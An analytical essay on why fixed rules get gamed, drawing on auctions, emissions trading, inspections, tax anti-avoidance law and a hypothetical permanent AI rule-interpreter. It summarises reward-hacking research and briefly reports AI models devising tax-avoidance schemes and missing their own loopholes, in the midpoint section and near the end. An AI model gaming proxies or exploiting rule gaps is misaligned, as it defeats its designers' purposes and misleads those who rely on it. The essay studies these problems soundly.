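Some rules work even if the designer does not know how much anyone values what is on offer. Suppose the lake town auctions a single fishing licence and wants it to go to whoever values it most. Anna values it at £700. If the winner had to pay her own bid, Anna would bid less than £700 and hope to win anyway. In a second-price auction, which the economist William Vickrey analysed in 1961, the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. The table shows Anna's gain.

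| Anna's bid | Best rival bids £500 | Best rival bids £650 | Best rival bids £800 |
|---|---|---|---|
| £600 | £200 | £0 | £0 |
| £700 | £200 | £50 | £0 |
| £900 | £200 | £50 | −£100 |

A bidder acting alone who values the item at £700 can never do better than to bid £700, whatever her rivals do. Her bid determines whether she wins but not what she pays, so she should win exactly when the price is below £700. Economists call a rule strategy-proof if honesty is always a best reply, whatever others do.

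Bidders can pay less by acting together. If Anna's closest rival agrees to bid nothing, she pays only the third-highest bid. The seller can also cheat by inventing a bid of £699.

A strategy-proof rule can disappoint its makers even when nobody games it. New Zealand sold radio spectrum through second-price auctions in 1990. In *Selling Spectrum Rights* (1994), the economist John McMillan reports that one firm bid NZ$100,000 and paid NZ$6, because that was the second-highest bid. The government later made winners pay what they had bid.

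Voting is harder to protect. Suppose nine councillors choose how to spend a grant. Four want a pier, three want a school, and two want a road but would take the school over the pier. If they all vote honestly, the pier wins. If the two who want the road vote for the school instead, the school wins by five votes to four.

Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved independently in the 1970s that changing the voting system cannot solve this problem in general. Suppose a rule uses people's rankings, and no element of chance, to pick one winner. Suppose also that at least three options can win and people may rank them in any order. Unless the rule always follows one person's ranking, somebody will sometimes do better by misreporting their own. The auction avoids this problem because its designer can assume that each bidder would rather pay less and doesn't care who else might win.

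### Measuring the harm itself

Regulators can sometimes measure the harm they want to prevent. In the 1970s, American rules limited the concentration of sulphur dioxide in the air near power stations. Utilities could meet these limits by building taller chimneys, which carried the gas away to fall as acid rain hundreds of miles downwind. Congress created the Acid Rain Program in 1990. The program, which began in 1995, counts the tons of sulphur dioxide that leave a chimney, whatever its height.

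1. A power station receives or buys allowances, each of which covers one ton of sulphur dioxide.
2. Instruments in the chimney measure its emissions continuously, and the operator sends the data to the EPA.
3. After the end of the year, the operator gives up one allowance for each ton emitted.
4. An operator without enough allowances pays a penalty of $2,000 per missing ton, adjusted for inflation since 1990, and loses the same number of allowances from the next year.

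A station that emitted 10,000 tons with 9,000 allowances would owe $2 million in 1990 dollars and 1,000 of the next year's allowances. In the late 1990s it could have bought the missing allowances for roughly $100 to $200 each. No official had to prove bad faith or set the fine, and almost every operator complied.

Building a taller chimney or switching off the instruments does not help an operator under this rule. When data are missing, the EPA's rules require an estimate in their place, and the estimate becomes less favourable to the operator as gaps become more frequent. By contrast, a county whose air monitor ran one day in six faced no such penalty for the five days without readings.

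The programme's cap still proved too loose as knowledge improved, even though nobody had gamed it. Congress had written a permanent cap of about nine million tons a year into the law. Richard Schmalensee and Robert Stavins explain in *The SO2 Allowance Trading System* (2013) that most of the benefits turned out to come from people breathing fewer fine particles, not from healthier lakes and forests. That justified a much lower cap. The EPA tried to tighten the limits by regulation, but a federal court ruled against its plan in 2008.

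Few harms can be measured as directly as emissions from a chimney. If the lake town replaced its limit on hull length with a limit on the weight of fish each boat brings to the quay, a crew near its limit could throw small dead fish overboard to make room for more valuable ones. The discarded fish would not count toward the limit, even though the council cares about the fish left in the lake.

### Relying on what is hard to fake

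A designer who cannot directly measure what a rule is meant to assess can give more weight to signs that are hard to fake. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025), in *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, tested this approach in Kenya, where lenders use phone data to set credit limits. They built an app that recorded how participants used their phones and paid them according to what it inferred. Some could earn up to 1,000 shillings if the app predicted that they had a high income.

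The researchers first paid randomly chosen participants to change one habit at a time, to learn how hard each one was to fake. People found it easier to increase their outgoing calls and messages than their incoming ones, and easier to fake text messages than calls. They could change the average length of their calls more easily than the variation in length.

In the model, each additional fake call is more trouble than the last. If a rule pays β shillings per call, and the trouble of making x extra calls is as bad for a person as losing cx²/2 shillings, he makes β/c extra calls. At 10 shillings per call, a busy shopkeeper with c = 2 makes five extra calls and earns 50 shillings from them, while a student with c = 0.5 makes 20 and earns 200.

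If everybody made five extra calls, the designer could subtract 50 shillings from every payment, much as the headmaster raised his cut-off. Faking does damage because some people do more of it than others. The student gains 150 shillings more than the shopkeeper by faking, and the rule wrongly treats this as a difference in income. If the rule pays only 4 shillings per call, the shopkeeper makes two extra calls and the student eight, worth 8 and 32 shillings, so the difference falls to 24. Cutting the weight on calls by 60% therefore removes 84% of the distortion, but it also loses some of the real information that calls give about income. The researchers' method is designed to find the best balance between these two effects, and it shifts weight towards habits that are harder to fake.

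When participants learned how the rules worked, the performance of standard rules fell by 23%, while that of the robust ones fell by only 9.3%. An earlier version of the paper, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2020), in *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning*, included a simulation that they chose to show how badly a standard rule can fail:

| Rule | Average squared error if nobody fakes | Average squared error if people respond to the rule |
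|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.3 | 3,961 |
| Robust, with correct faking costs | 9.2 | 1.9 |
| Robust, with wrong faking costs | 6.9 | 10.8 |

In the last row, the designer believed faking was twice as hard as it was and ignored how faking one habit makes another easier or harder to fake. The resulting rule was far better than the standard one but several times less accurate than it could have been. The robust rule built with the correct difficulty of faking also did worse when nobody faked, because it corrected for faking that didn't happen. A fixed rule of this kind could therefore become less accurate if faking became easier or harder.

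The usual alternative is to retrain the rule whenever people adapt. In the simulation, a designer who did this had to announce more than a thousand successive rules to get close to the robust one. The makers of a fixed rule can announce only one, so they gain more than most designers from anticipating the response. They also have more to lose from a mistake. Björkegren and colleagues warn that a rule built on wrong assumptions about how people respond could perform much worse. Their experiment could not show how much it changes over decades how hard or expensive it is to fake behavior, and a free messaging app could change the cost of sending a text within a year or two.

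### Inspecting at random

A fixed rule can leave the timing of inspections to chance. In *Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test* (2006), the economist Edward Lazear asked whether police should tell drivers which stretches of road they are watching. He found that the answer depends on how much road the police can watch.

Suppose a fish seller makes $30 a day selling illegal fish, and the fine is $200. She stops if the chance of an inspection is above 15%. She works at two markets, and the inspectors have enough staff to visit one market on 40% of its trading days or both on 20%. If they visit both at random, she stops selling illegal fish altogether. If they visit only one, she stops there and carries on at the other. With half as many staff, they could visit both markets on only 10% of days, which would not deter her at either. They would do better to announce that they will concentrate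 on one market, where they could visit on 20% of days and deter her.

For *Slippery Fish*, Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak (2022) ran an experiment with fish sellers in Chile, where the law bans the sale of hake each September, when the fish breed. In 2015 the government sent inspectors to 83 groups of vendors who travel together between street markets, and left 23 groups uninspected. Inspectors visited some groups on a regular schedule and others on random days. Surveyors posing as shoppers then tried to buy hake.

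Unpredictable inspections reduced the share of stalls selling hake by 19 percentage points compared with uninspected groups. Predictable ones reduced it by 6 points, which could have been chance. Vendors appear to have learned the regular schedules and moved their illegal sales to other days and markets. But the unpredictable schedule was more expensive because inspectors had to be available for longer.

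More frequent inspections did not clearly help. The reduction was 16 points with one visit a week and 7 points with two, though the difference was not statistically significant. Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak suggest that vendors also learn from each visit how inspectors work. Suppose the seller in the example learns that inspectors rarely open the cooler behind her stall. Hiding the fish there costs her $5 in lost sales but halves her chance of a fine. With inspections on 20% of days, she loses an average of $10 a day selling openly but earns $5 selling from the cooler.

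Some vendors hid hake in coolers. Others put fresh hake on ice and claimed they had caught it in August, before the ban. By the end of the month, nearly 70% of the stalls still selling hake in inspected areas were doing one or the other. The law banned frozen hake too, but inspectors were much less likely to fine people for it. An automatic enforcer would have fined them all, unless the drafters had made an exception for fish caught before September, which might have seemed fair.

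Random timing makes it harder to dodge inspections, but it doesn't stop people from relabelling what inspectors find. A permanent enforcer would also need a source of randomness that nobody could copy. If a program calculates its inspection dates from a fixed starting number, anyone with the program and the number can calculate them too.

### When a test cannot be gamed at all

Computer scientists have worked out how closely a test must match its purpose to prevent gaming. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) studies programs that learn by trial and error to collect a numerical reward. The designer has a true reward in mind but gives the program a proxy. Skalse, Howe and colleagues call the two rewards hackable if the proxy ranks one course of action above another and the true reward ranks them the other way round.

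Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, where each clean room is worth 1 to the owner. If the proxy rewards only the attic, the robot will prefer cleaning the attic to cleaning both other rooms, although the owner would prefer the two clean rooms. If the proxy gives 1 each for the attic and the bedroom and nothing for the kitchen, the robot may be indifferent between results that the owner ranks differently, but it never prefers the worse one.

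The proxy is safe only if the robot must either clean a room or leave it alone. If the robot can also clean a room with some probability, cleaning the attic half the time scores 0.5 on the proxy, and always cleaning the kitchen scores 0. The owner values the first at 0.5 and the second at 1, so the proxy is hackable.

Skalse and colleagues prove that this happens whenever the robot can vary its behaviour freely, even within a small range. The only unhackable proxies are then those that rank every course of action exactly as the true reward does and those that rank them all equally. Any other proxy increases in a different direction from the true reward, so some small change in behaviour raises the proxy and lowers the true reward. This remains true even among behaviours that score close to the maximum.

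A pass-or-fail rule is easier to check when people choose between definite actions. By the same definition, it is unhackable only if the worst way to pass is at least as good as the best way to fail. For the lake's rule to meet that condition, a wide boat that passes and goes out twice a day would have to do no more harm than the retired couple's 8.2-metre sailing boat, which fails but never catches a fish.

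Most rules fail this condition, but that does not mean people will game them. The definition also counts reversals that nobody is likely to find or profit from. Skalse and colleagues note that a robot is very unlikely to solve climate change while learning to wash dishes, however badly its dishwashing reward ranks that outcome. They add that, with some care, designers have usually avoided reward hacking in practice.

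Skalse and colleagues prove, however, that if there are only finitely many courses of action, some useful proxy is always unhackable without copying the true ranking. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) fixes a small gap in the proof, which needs the courses of action to differ in more than one dimension. It also shows that there is no such guarantee for a designer who has the right goal but an imperfect model of how the world works, like a council that tests its rule on simulated boats.

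Skalse and colleagues conclude that to prevent reward hacking, designers must restrict what a program can do or how hard it optimizes. The makers of a fixed rule can try to restrict what people are allowed to do, but they can't easily stop people from pursuing their own interests.

### Forbidding whatever the rule does not permit

Most rules permit everything they do not forbid, so an invention the drafters never imagined is legal by default. The lake town could reverse this by listing three approved boats, specifying the exact length, width, depth and nets of each, and banning everything else. The wide boat would then be illegal from the start, as would a drone that drags a net across the water.

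Britain took a similar approach to drugs. Each time Parliament banned a "legal high", dealers had switched to selling a slightly different chemical. The Psychoactive Substances Act 2016 banned the supply of almost any substance people take for its effect on the mind, with exemptions that include alcohol, caffeine and medicines. Dealers could no longer make a drug legal by changing its molecule. A Home Office review in 2018 found that high-street shops had largely stopped selling these drugs, though street dealers had taken over some of the trade.

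People who can no longer use a gap in a ban can try to claim an exemption. In 2017 a London prosecution over nitrous oxide, or laughing gas, collapsed after the defence argued that the gas counted as a medicine because hospitals use it as an anaesthetic. The Court of Appeal later rejected that argument for gas sold to get people high. An automatic system that listed nitrous oxide as a medicine would have had to allow those sales.

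Default prohibition therefore stops new things from being legal just because they are new, but people can still relabel them as something already permitted. A list of permitted words would not have stopped Chinese internet users from writing about falling trees and scattering monkeys. A list of permitted boats also doesn't limit how often each boat goes out. To get the benefit of a finite set of actions, the council would have to specify every detail that affects the fish, including the hours, the bait and the number of trips.

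The rule also forbids harmless and useful inventions. In the first year the town might lose nothing, because the three approved boats are the ones people already use. Fifty years later it would still be banning safer hulls, cleaner engines and a rescue launch. Under default prohibition, missed opportunities accumulate instead of loopholes, and the people who suffer from them have a strong reason to find an approved label for what they want to use.

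### Halting change

An even more drastic approach is to stop new cases from arising. Forethought mentions that an institution determined to preserve its values could halt technological and social progress so that it never met a situation its original values could not clearly judge. The purpose would also be to keep the enforcer from drifting, but halting change would deprive people of new ways to game its rules as well.

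This sets m, the number of new loopholes per year in the earlier model, to zero. People would still find the loopholes that already exist. They could build the wide boat, for example, using only timber and tools that the town already has.

Relabelling takes even less invention, because the 999-year lease, the triple contract and the common recovery all relied on legal forms that people already knew. To prevent such tricks, an institution would have to freeze contracts, court procedure and language as well as technology.

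Stopping change would do enormous harm. People would go without every medicine not yet invented, and any injustice that existed at the time would probably continue. Forethought points out that stopping technology too early could even destroy the institution, for example by preventing it from leaving Earth before the planet becomes uninhabitable.

A ban on change would also need a test for what counts as new. If the lake town allowed people to repair old boats but not to build new ones, a boatbuilder could replace an old hull plank by plank until it was twice as wide.

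## Fixing the purpose instead of the wording

The lake town's council could have made a single sentence permanent instead of a rule about hull lengths: "Nobody may fish in a way that takes more than the lake can replace." It could then have appointed an interpreter to apply that sentence to any new boat or fishing method. The interpreter would have worked out how much fish the first wide boat could carry and turned it away. The interpreter would also have turned away a drone dragging a net, even though nobody on the council had imagined one.

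This reply rejects the first step in the argument for hollowing out, which is that a rule's wording and purpose differ in some cases. If compliance is judged by the rule's purpose, a scheme that defeats that purpose breaks the rule. Tax courts have worked roughly like this for ninety years, though their human judges disagree with one another and are replaced over time.

### Deciding before or after people act

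Lawyers call the council's sentence a standard. *Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) distinguishes rules from standards by when their content is decided. Lawmakers decide what a rule requires before people act, as with a speed limit of 30 miles an hour. With a standard, such as "drive at a reasonable speed", a court decides afterwards.

A rule costs more to write than a standard but less each time it is applied. Suppose the town would spend £200,000 studying leases and drafting a rule about them, while each disputed lease would cost £1,000 to settle under a standard. The rule is cheaper once there are more than 200 disputes, so rules suit situations that are common and similar.

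Gaming complicates this sum because, as Weisbach pointed out, the number of odd leases depends partly on how the town taxes them. In a later survey, *General Characteristics of Rules*, Kaplow (1997) notes that a more complex regime can save money if it discourages people from manipulating their transactions. Permanence also matters, because a permanent rule about boats contains only what the council knew when it wrote the rule, whereas an interpreter can use whatever people know about drones when one arrives.

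### Principles that outrank rules

John Braithwaite, an Australian scholar of regulation, argued in *Rules and Principles* (2002) that principles give people more certainty than rules do when matters are complex and changing and the stakes are large. He accepted that rules provide certainty in simple, stable matters with little money at stake. In complex areas, detailed rules multiply because each one gives well-advised people something to plan around, and the government responds with another. Eventually nobody can say how the rules all fit together.

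Some of his evidence came from nursing homes, where he and his colleagues found that Australian inspectors applying 31 broad standards agreed with one another more reliably than American inspectors applying hundreds of detailed ones. This finding may not carry over to tax, because the inspectors were judging the care of residents, and few nursing homes have advisers as inventive at getting around rules as a multinational's tax department.

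*Making tax law more certain* proposes that the legislature enact binding principles, including one against avoidance, and then write perhaps a dozen sets of rules for the most common transactions. If a rule and a principle conflict, the principle takes precedence. In the town that charged £1,000 on house sales, the principle might be that anyone who acquires the lasting use of a house must pay the charge. The rule that a transfer of ownership counts as a sale would then be only an example of that principle, and someone who took a 999-year lease would still owe the £1,000.

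The Australian Treasury's *The coherent principles approach to tax* (2019) similarly attributes part of the complexity of Australian tax law to drafters who treated the technical rules as ends in themselves, and it recommends writing the intended outcome into the law.

It is hard to know in advance whether this will make the law more certain. In *Certainty and Discretion in New Zealand Regulation*, Kalderimis, Nixon and Smith accept that standards sometimes give more certainty than rules. But they cite Braithwaite's own point that it is often unclear which will do so, because that depends on how people respond. Braithwaite also wanted judges, practitioners and the public to develop a shared sense of what the principles mean, and they would have to keep doing so for as long as the principles lasted.

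### Mrs Gregory's six-day company

Evelyn Gregory owned an American company that held 1,000 shares in Monitor Securities. If her company had handed her the shares, she would have owed tax on them as a dividend. But shareholders could receive shares tax-free in a corporate reorganisation, which the law defined to include a transfer of assets to a second company that the same people controlled. In September 1928 she arranged a transfer that followed that definition exactly.

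1. On 18 September she set up a new company, Averill.
2. Three days later her old company transferred the Monitor shares to Averill, which issued its own shares to her.
3. On 24 September she dissolved Averill, which had done no other business, and took the Monitor shares.
4. She sold them for $133,333 and reported a capital gain of about $76,000, on which the tax rate was lower than on a dividend.

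In *Gregory v. Helvering* (1935), the Supreme Court agreed that people may arrange their affairs to pay less tax. But it asked whether what Gregory had done, apart from the tax motive, was "the thing which the statute intended". Congress had wanted to help businesses that were really reorganising, and Averill, the company she had created, had no business. She therefore owed tax as if she had received a dividend.

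American judges developed this reasoning into the economic substance doctrine, which Congress wrote into the tax code in 2010. Where the doctrine applies, a transaction must meaningfully change the taxpayer's economic position, apart from its effect on federal income tax, and the taxpayer must have a substantial purpose other than saving that tax. The common trust fund scheme that OpenAI's model devised would have to pass both tests.

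The British judge Lord Templeman drew a simpler line between mitigating tax and avoiding it in a New Zealand case, which Prebble and Prebble (2010) discuss in *Does the Use of General Anti-Avoidance Rules ... Breach Principles of the Rule of Law?* Taxpayers are mitigating if they really bear the loss or expense that earns the tax reduction, and avoiding if they get the reduction without bearing it. On this test, a householder who bricked up his windows was mitigating, because he lost the daylight, but a buyer who took a 999-year lease was avoiding tax, since he gave up almost nothing.

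### Project Soy

Judges still disagree about when purpose should override wording. In 2017 Congress gave companies a deduction for certain foreign dividends and also taxed some foreign income, but the two provisions took effect on different dates. Davis Polk's *Divided 10th Circuit Affirms District Court Economic Substance Doctrine* describes how Liberty Global, a telecommunications group, exploited the gap. In 2018 the company carried out a restructuring called Project Soy and claimed a $2.4 billion deduction from it.

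On 21 April 2026 the Tenth Circuit, a federal appeals court, rejected the deduction two to one. Bloomberg Tax's *Liberty Global $110 Million Tax Plan Fails Substance Test* (2026) reports that the group lost its claim to a $110 million refund. Proskauer's *In Liberty Global, the Tenth Circuit Leaves Taxpayers with an Opinion* adds that the court imposed a 40% penalty. The majority held that the doctrine applies at least when a taxpayer tries to "mechanically utilize" the tax code for a benefit Congress did not intend.

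Steptoe's *Tenth Circuit Endorses Broad Application of Economic Substance Doctrine* reports that the court judged the restructuring as a whole, even if some of its steps were ordinary business transactions. An enforcer that checked each step separately could have passed them all.

The statute covers transactions to which the doctrine is "relevant", and the majority and the dissenting judge differed mainly over what this requires, as explained in Federal Tax Procedure's *Liberty Global's Tax Scam Fails in Tenth Circuit* (2026), a blog post that applauds the ruling. Davis Polk complains that the decision gives no meaningful guidance and is hard to reconcile with a recent Tax Court opinion. In Bloomberg Tax's *Liberty Global Seen Boosting IRS on Economic Substance Doctrine* (2026), Tyler Martinez, who directs litigation for a taxpayers' organisation, expects the tax authority to use the doctrine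 more aggressively.

The case also shows how hard it can be to establish a law's purpose. Congress wrote both dates that created the gap. To deny the deduction, the judges had to conclude that Congress had not meant to give anybody this benefit, which they could not infer from the dates alone.

### A reasonable view of what is reasonable

For many years Britain had no general statute against tax avoidance, and its courts sometimes allowed obvious schemes. Prebble and Prebble describe a 1988 case about a tax on gains from developing land, which exempted the first £50,000. A company called Bowater had a buyer for some land, but first sold one-fifth shares in it to five related companies for £36,000 each. Each company then sold its share to the buyer for £50,000, making a profit of £14,000, well within the exemption. The House of Lords accepted all the sales as genuine, and nobody paid the tax.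 In a later case, *Mayes*, Lord Justice Toulson agreed only reluctantly to a result that "instinctively seems wrong, because it bears no relation to commercial reality".

Parliament passed a general anti-abuse rule in 2013. It lets the tax authority, HMRC, cancel the benefit of a scheme if taking part "cannot reasonably be regarded as a reasonable course of action". This double test protects taxpayers, because the rule does not apply if eight out of ten experts think a scheme is unreasonable but the other two hold a defensible view that it is acceptable.

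HMRC must also consult an independent panel before using the rule. The panel's first ruling, on an employer that rewarded its staff with gold through an employee benefit trust, went in HMRC's favour, according to International Tax Review's *Boost for HMRC after first GAAR ruling*. When firms had earlier moved their bonuses from shares to fine wine, the government had needed new wording for each move, but the panel could object to gold whether or not the rules listed it.

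British judges can still read a purpose test narrowly. The tax treaty between Britain and Ireland denies an exemption to anyone who buys a claim mainly to take advantage of the exemption. HMRC argued that an Irish company, Burlington, must have had that purpose because its purchase would have made no economic sense otherwise. Solicitors Journal's *HMRC v Burlington Loan Management* reports that the Court of Appeal rejected this argument, reasoning that taking advantage of the exemption meant more than benefiting from it.

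### How well purpose tests work

Prebble and Prebble judge that most countries with general anti-avoidance rules find them reasonably effective, though not foolproof. This is an overall assessment, and a success rate based on court cases would be misleading because authorities choose which schemes to challenge, and schemes that nervous taxpayers abandon never reach court. Duff is more cautious. In *Responsive Regulation, Tax Compliance, and Tax Avoidance*, he calls these rules notoriously difficult to apply in common-law countries with a tradition of detailed tax legislation, and he supports Braithwaite's mixture of rules and principles partly because stated principles would guide judges.

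Australia's experience suggests that how judges interpret a rule matters more than how it is worded. While Sir Garfield Barwick was Chief Justice, the tax authority seldom won cases using the country's general rule against tax avoidance. In one case, a university student bought an interest in a farming trust that paid him a dollar a year. This made him a "primary producer", who could average his income over several years as farmers did. The High Court allowed him to average his later salary with the years when he had earned little.

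Parliament replaced the rule in 1981 with a more detailed one. But after Barwick retired, the High Court began to give the old rule some force again, though its wording hadn't changed. This enforcer drift made the rule more effective. If Australia had used an interpreter that couldn't change, the result would have depended on whether its designers had modeled it on Barwick or his successors.

### The rule-of-law objection

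Taxpayers need to know what they owe, and they cannot work it out from a general anti-avoidance rule. Hart called the uncertain edge of a rule its penumbra. Prebble and Prebble remark that general anti-avoidance rules are arguably "nothing but penumbra", since legislators pass them to catch schemes they cannot predict. They compare such a rule with a notorious 1935 decree in the Free City of Danzig, which criminalized anything that deserved punishment according to "sound popular feeling".

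Philosophers object to unpredictable laws for different reasons. Friedrich Hayek thought that such laws coerce people, who can choose whether to come under a law only if they know it in advance. Joseph Raz held that a law insults people's dignity if it encourages them to plan and then frustrates their plans. Procedure can make matters worse. *The Burden of Proof in Taxation Disputes* objects that in Australia, once the tax commissioner decides that somebody has avoided tax, the taxpayer has to prove otherwise.

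Prebble and Prebble agree that general anti-avoidance rules breach the rule of law, but they think the breach is justified. Successful avoidance means that people in the same economic position pay different amounts of tax. It also draws money into projects that make sense only for tax reasons. In one New Zealand scheme, investors claimed deductions for money they had never spent, treating a film that had cost, say, $1,000 as if it had cost $2,000. More detailed rules would give tax planners more details to exploit, so a general rule works because it is vague.

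They also doubt that fear of these rules stops honest business. One of them has often asked meetings of tax professionals for examples of legitimate deals that clients abandoned for this reason, and nobody has offered any. This evidence is only informal, and advisers may not want to discuss their clients' affairs. Company directors often claim a duty to minimise tax, but *Defining taxpayer responsibility* argues that the law should give them more direction about how to balance their duties instead of leaving this to morality.

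The replies are more convincing for tax than for crime. A taxpayer who loses usually pays what he would have owed without the scheme, whereas somebody in Danzig could go to prison. Heavy tax penalties make this difference smaller. A company has a fair complaint if it faces a 40% penalty under a doctrine whose scope judges disagree on.

### What inspectors in Gujarat knew

Officials can also use discretion to decide whom to inspect. For *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018), Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan worked with the environmental regulator in Gujarat, India. They doubled the rate of inspections for a randomly chosen group of industrial plants and required the regulator to assign the extra visits at random. These plants complied only slightly more than the others.

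The random visits found fewer extreme polluters than the visits the regulator chose itself. Duflo and colleagues used the data to model how the regulator chose which plants to inspect. In the model, half the plants receive less than one inspection a year, while those the regulator expects to be dirtiest may receive ten. They estimate that the chosen inspections reduce pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones.

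The regulator managed this with poor information because it didn't need to be very good at guessing. Suppose 10 plants in 100 are filthy and an official can visit 20. Random visits will find two of the filthy ones on average. If she follows complaints and her memory of past visits instead, and only 30% of her guesses are right, she finds six.

In Chile, random inspection timing helped because fish sellers learned regular schedules. The Indian result is consistent with this, since an inspector can choose targets by judgement and still arrive unannounced. But the threefold advantage comes from a model, not directly from the experiment. A regulator that can choose whom to visit can also take bribes to stay away. A machine could use the same discretion without taking bribes, if someone supplied it with the complaints and made sure they were truthful.

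### Learning where the interpreter draws the line

If a deterministic AI system replaced the judges and nobody ever changed it, the same case would always get the same verdict. The system would be a fixed function f that takes a description of a case, x, and returns pass or fail. People could learn how f behaves by watching it.

Suppose the house-sale town uses such an interpreter to decide whether a lease amounts to a sale. A solicitor wants to find the shortest lease that counts as a sale, which could be anywhere from one year to 1,000. He asks about 500 years, then about 250 or 750 depending on the answer, and keeps halving the range until he finds it, which takes about ten questions. If leases of 60 years or more count, buyers who dislike the charge will ask for 59-year leases.

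That need not hurt the town. A family with a 59-year lease may find it hard to borrow against the house or leave it to their grandchildren. If the interpreter is right that such a lease falls short of ownership, the family has given up something real, and the town never meant to charge them. Leases would cluster just below 60 years, but the town would still get the effect it wanted, as did the school that set its cut-off at 60 books. The interpreter could also reduce the jump in the charge at 60 years by basing it on how much of the house's value each lease transfers.

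A planner gains from learning where the interpreter draws the line only if the interpreter sometimes misjudges the purpose or the facts and passes a case that defeats the rule's purpose. If there are no such cases, studying the interpreter's decisions will show him only ways to do what the rule's makers wanted.

But a few mistakes may be enough. Suppose the interpreter wrongly passes one abusive scheme in 1,000, and a planner can test schemes on a private copy for £1 each. If the mistakes are independent, he has a 63% chance of finding at least one scheme that passes after 1,000 tries, and more than a 99% chance after 5,000. Everyone can then use the scheme forever, because the interpreter will always pass it. A human court with the same error rate would be much safer, since each attempt takes years and may end in a penalty.

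One mistake in 1,000 is also optimistic by current standards. The model that Liu and colleagues trained in SocioHack flagged only 37% of its own loopholes as exploitative. Later models will probably do better, but a permanent interpreter would face planners who used them.

The makers could make it harder to search for the interpreter's mistakes by hiding it, charging a fee for each question and answering only about transactions that people were about to carry out. Those restrictions would revive the rule-of-law objection. An interpreter that anyone can consult for free, and that always keeps to its answer, gives people better guidance than any tax court, but planners can use the same answers to look for its mistakes.

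### Verdicts that turn into rules

Courts that apply a standard tend to make it more precise. A judge deciding what counts as a reasonable speed lists the factors she considered, the next judge follows the list, and lawyers start advising clients about it. In *The Tyranny of Choice and the Rulification of Standards* (2005), Schauer argues that people who apply standards often turn them into rules in this way.

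An interpreter that never changes automatically follows its own precedents, even if nobody writes them down. Once it has approved a scheme, other people can copy the details. After the Bowater decision, another landowner could also have split his land into five shares, but British judges could later distinguish his case from Bowater's, and Parliament could change the law. Neither could happen with an unchanging interpreter. If its makers let it reconsider past verdicts in the light of experience, it could correct its mistakes, but people could no longer rely on its answers and might teach it new mistakes.

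### Purposes that run out

The lake town's permanent sentence limits the total catch but doesn't divide it among the fishermen. Suppose the lake can replace 600 tonnes a year and 80 fishermen each want to catch 10. The interpreter considers the boats one by one, and none takes more than the lake can replace, but together they would take 800 tonnes. The interpreter has to turn 20 away or cut everyone to 7.5 tonnes, and the purpose gives it no reason to prefer either. Either choice in effect creates a quota, with a new limit for people to plan around.

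Purposes also conflict. The Congress that taxed Mrs Gregory's dividends also wanted businesses to reorganise freely, so a judge had to decide how much to sacrifice one aim for the other. The judges and theologians who accepted ways around entails and bans on interest faced similar choices, and some of them may have cared more about trade than about the prohibition. A faithful interpreter would need its makers to say how much each aim mattered, even in situations they had not thought of, and planners would look for cases where the makers had said nothing.

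### Staged facts

An interpreter that understands a rule's purpose perfectly can still reach the wrong verdict from a misleading account of the facts. Courts applying the economic substance doctrine examine a taxpayer's purpose, so a company can have an adviser write a memo about business reasons before it signs anything. If the memo is a lie, this is evasion, but the company could also arrange for the reasons to be true. Mrs Gregory might have kept Averill open for two years, with a rented office and a small trade in mortgages. If that had cost her $2,000 and saved her $10,000 in tax, she would have come out ahead, and the interpreter would have had to decide whether the company existed to trade in mortgages or to avoid tax.

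People who benefit from a verdict often supply the evidence for it. In an earlier experiment in Gujarat, the same four economists found that private auditors, whom the plants chose and paid, systematically reported pollution just below the limit when the true figure was often higher. An AI interpreter that relied on those reports would have passed the plants for years, even if its judgement was sound.

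### Fresh judges for new cases

To keep an AI enforcer's values from drifting, Forethought suggested consulting fresh copies of it on hard cases. Each copy would learn only what it needed to know about the new situation. To reduce the influence of any one briefing, the institution could brief several copies differently, let some advise on how to brief the others, and have them all discuss the answer.

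The same procedure would help against some gaming. Suppose that a clever description of a scheme fools each copy 30% of the time. If 11 copies read independent descriptions and vote, the chance that a majority is wrong falls to about 8%. But if all 11 descriptions rely on the same false valuation, the copies will make the same mistake, and adding more copies won't help.

A planner would therefore try to influence the briefing. A judge from a century ago knows nothing about the industry it is ruling on, and much of what it hears will come from people in that industry. It also does not remember an adviser's last ten schemes unless somebody includes them in the briefing, whereas a human tax inspector who has dealt with a firm for twenty years starts out suspicious.

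The copies might never agree on some cases. Forethought says that a cautious institution could keep its AI systems away from such cases and accept a safe answer that isn't the best one. In the lake town, this might mean refusing any boat the judges disagreed about. Fishermen could not then profit by confusing the judges, but the town would also turn away useful boats, as it would if it banned everything it had not approved. If the safe answer were instead to let these boats through, fishermen would have a reason to design confusing boats.

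### Whether these are still fixed rules

By Schauer's definition, the council's interpreter does not follow a rule about boats, because it decides each case by the purpose. Schauer also sees rules largely as ways to allocate power. The eight-metre limit gave the power to the councillors who chose the number and left none to the gate. The sentence about the lake gives most of the power to the interpreter, and so to whoever built it and chose its training data.

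In another sense the regime is as fixed as the gate. If the interpreter never changes, its verdict on every possible case is settled from the day it starts work. The whole AI system now serves as the rule's wording, in place of a number. It should follow the purpose much more closely than a length limit does, so a drone or an odd hull would be less likely to slip past it. New technology would still open some gaps each year, though fewer than in a length limit, because the system has to judge new things using old training and briefings from other people.

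However, nobody could read this wording. A fisherman can check an eight-metre limit with a tape measure and argue about it with his neighbours. He would have to ask the interpreter whether it would allow his next boat, and he might not understand the answer.
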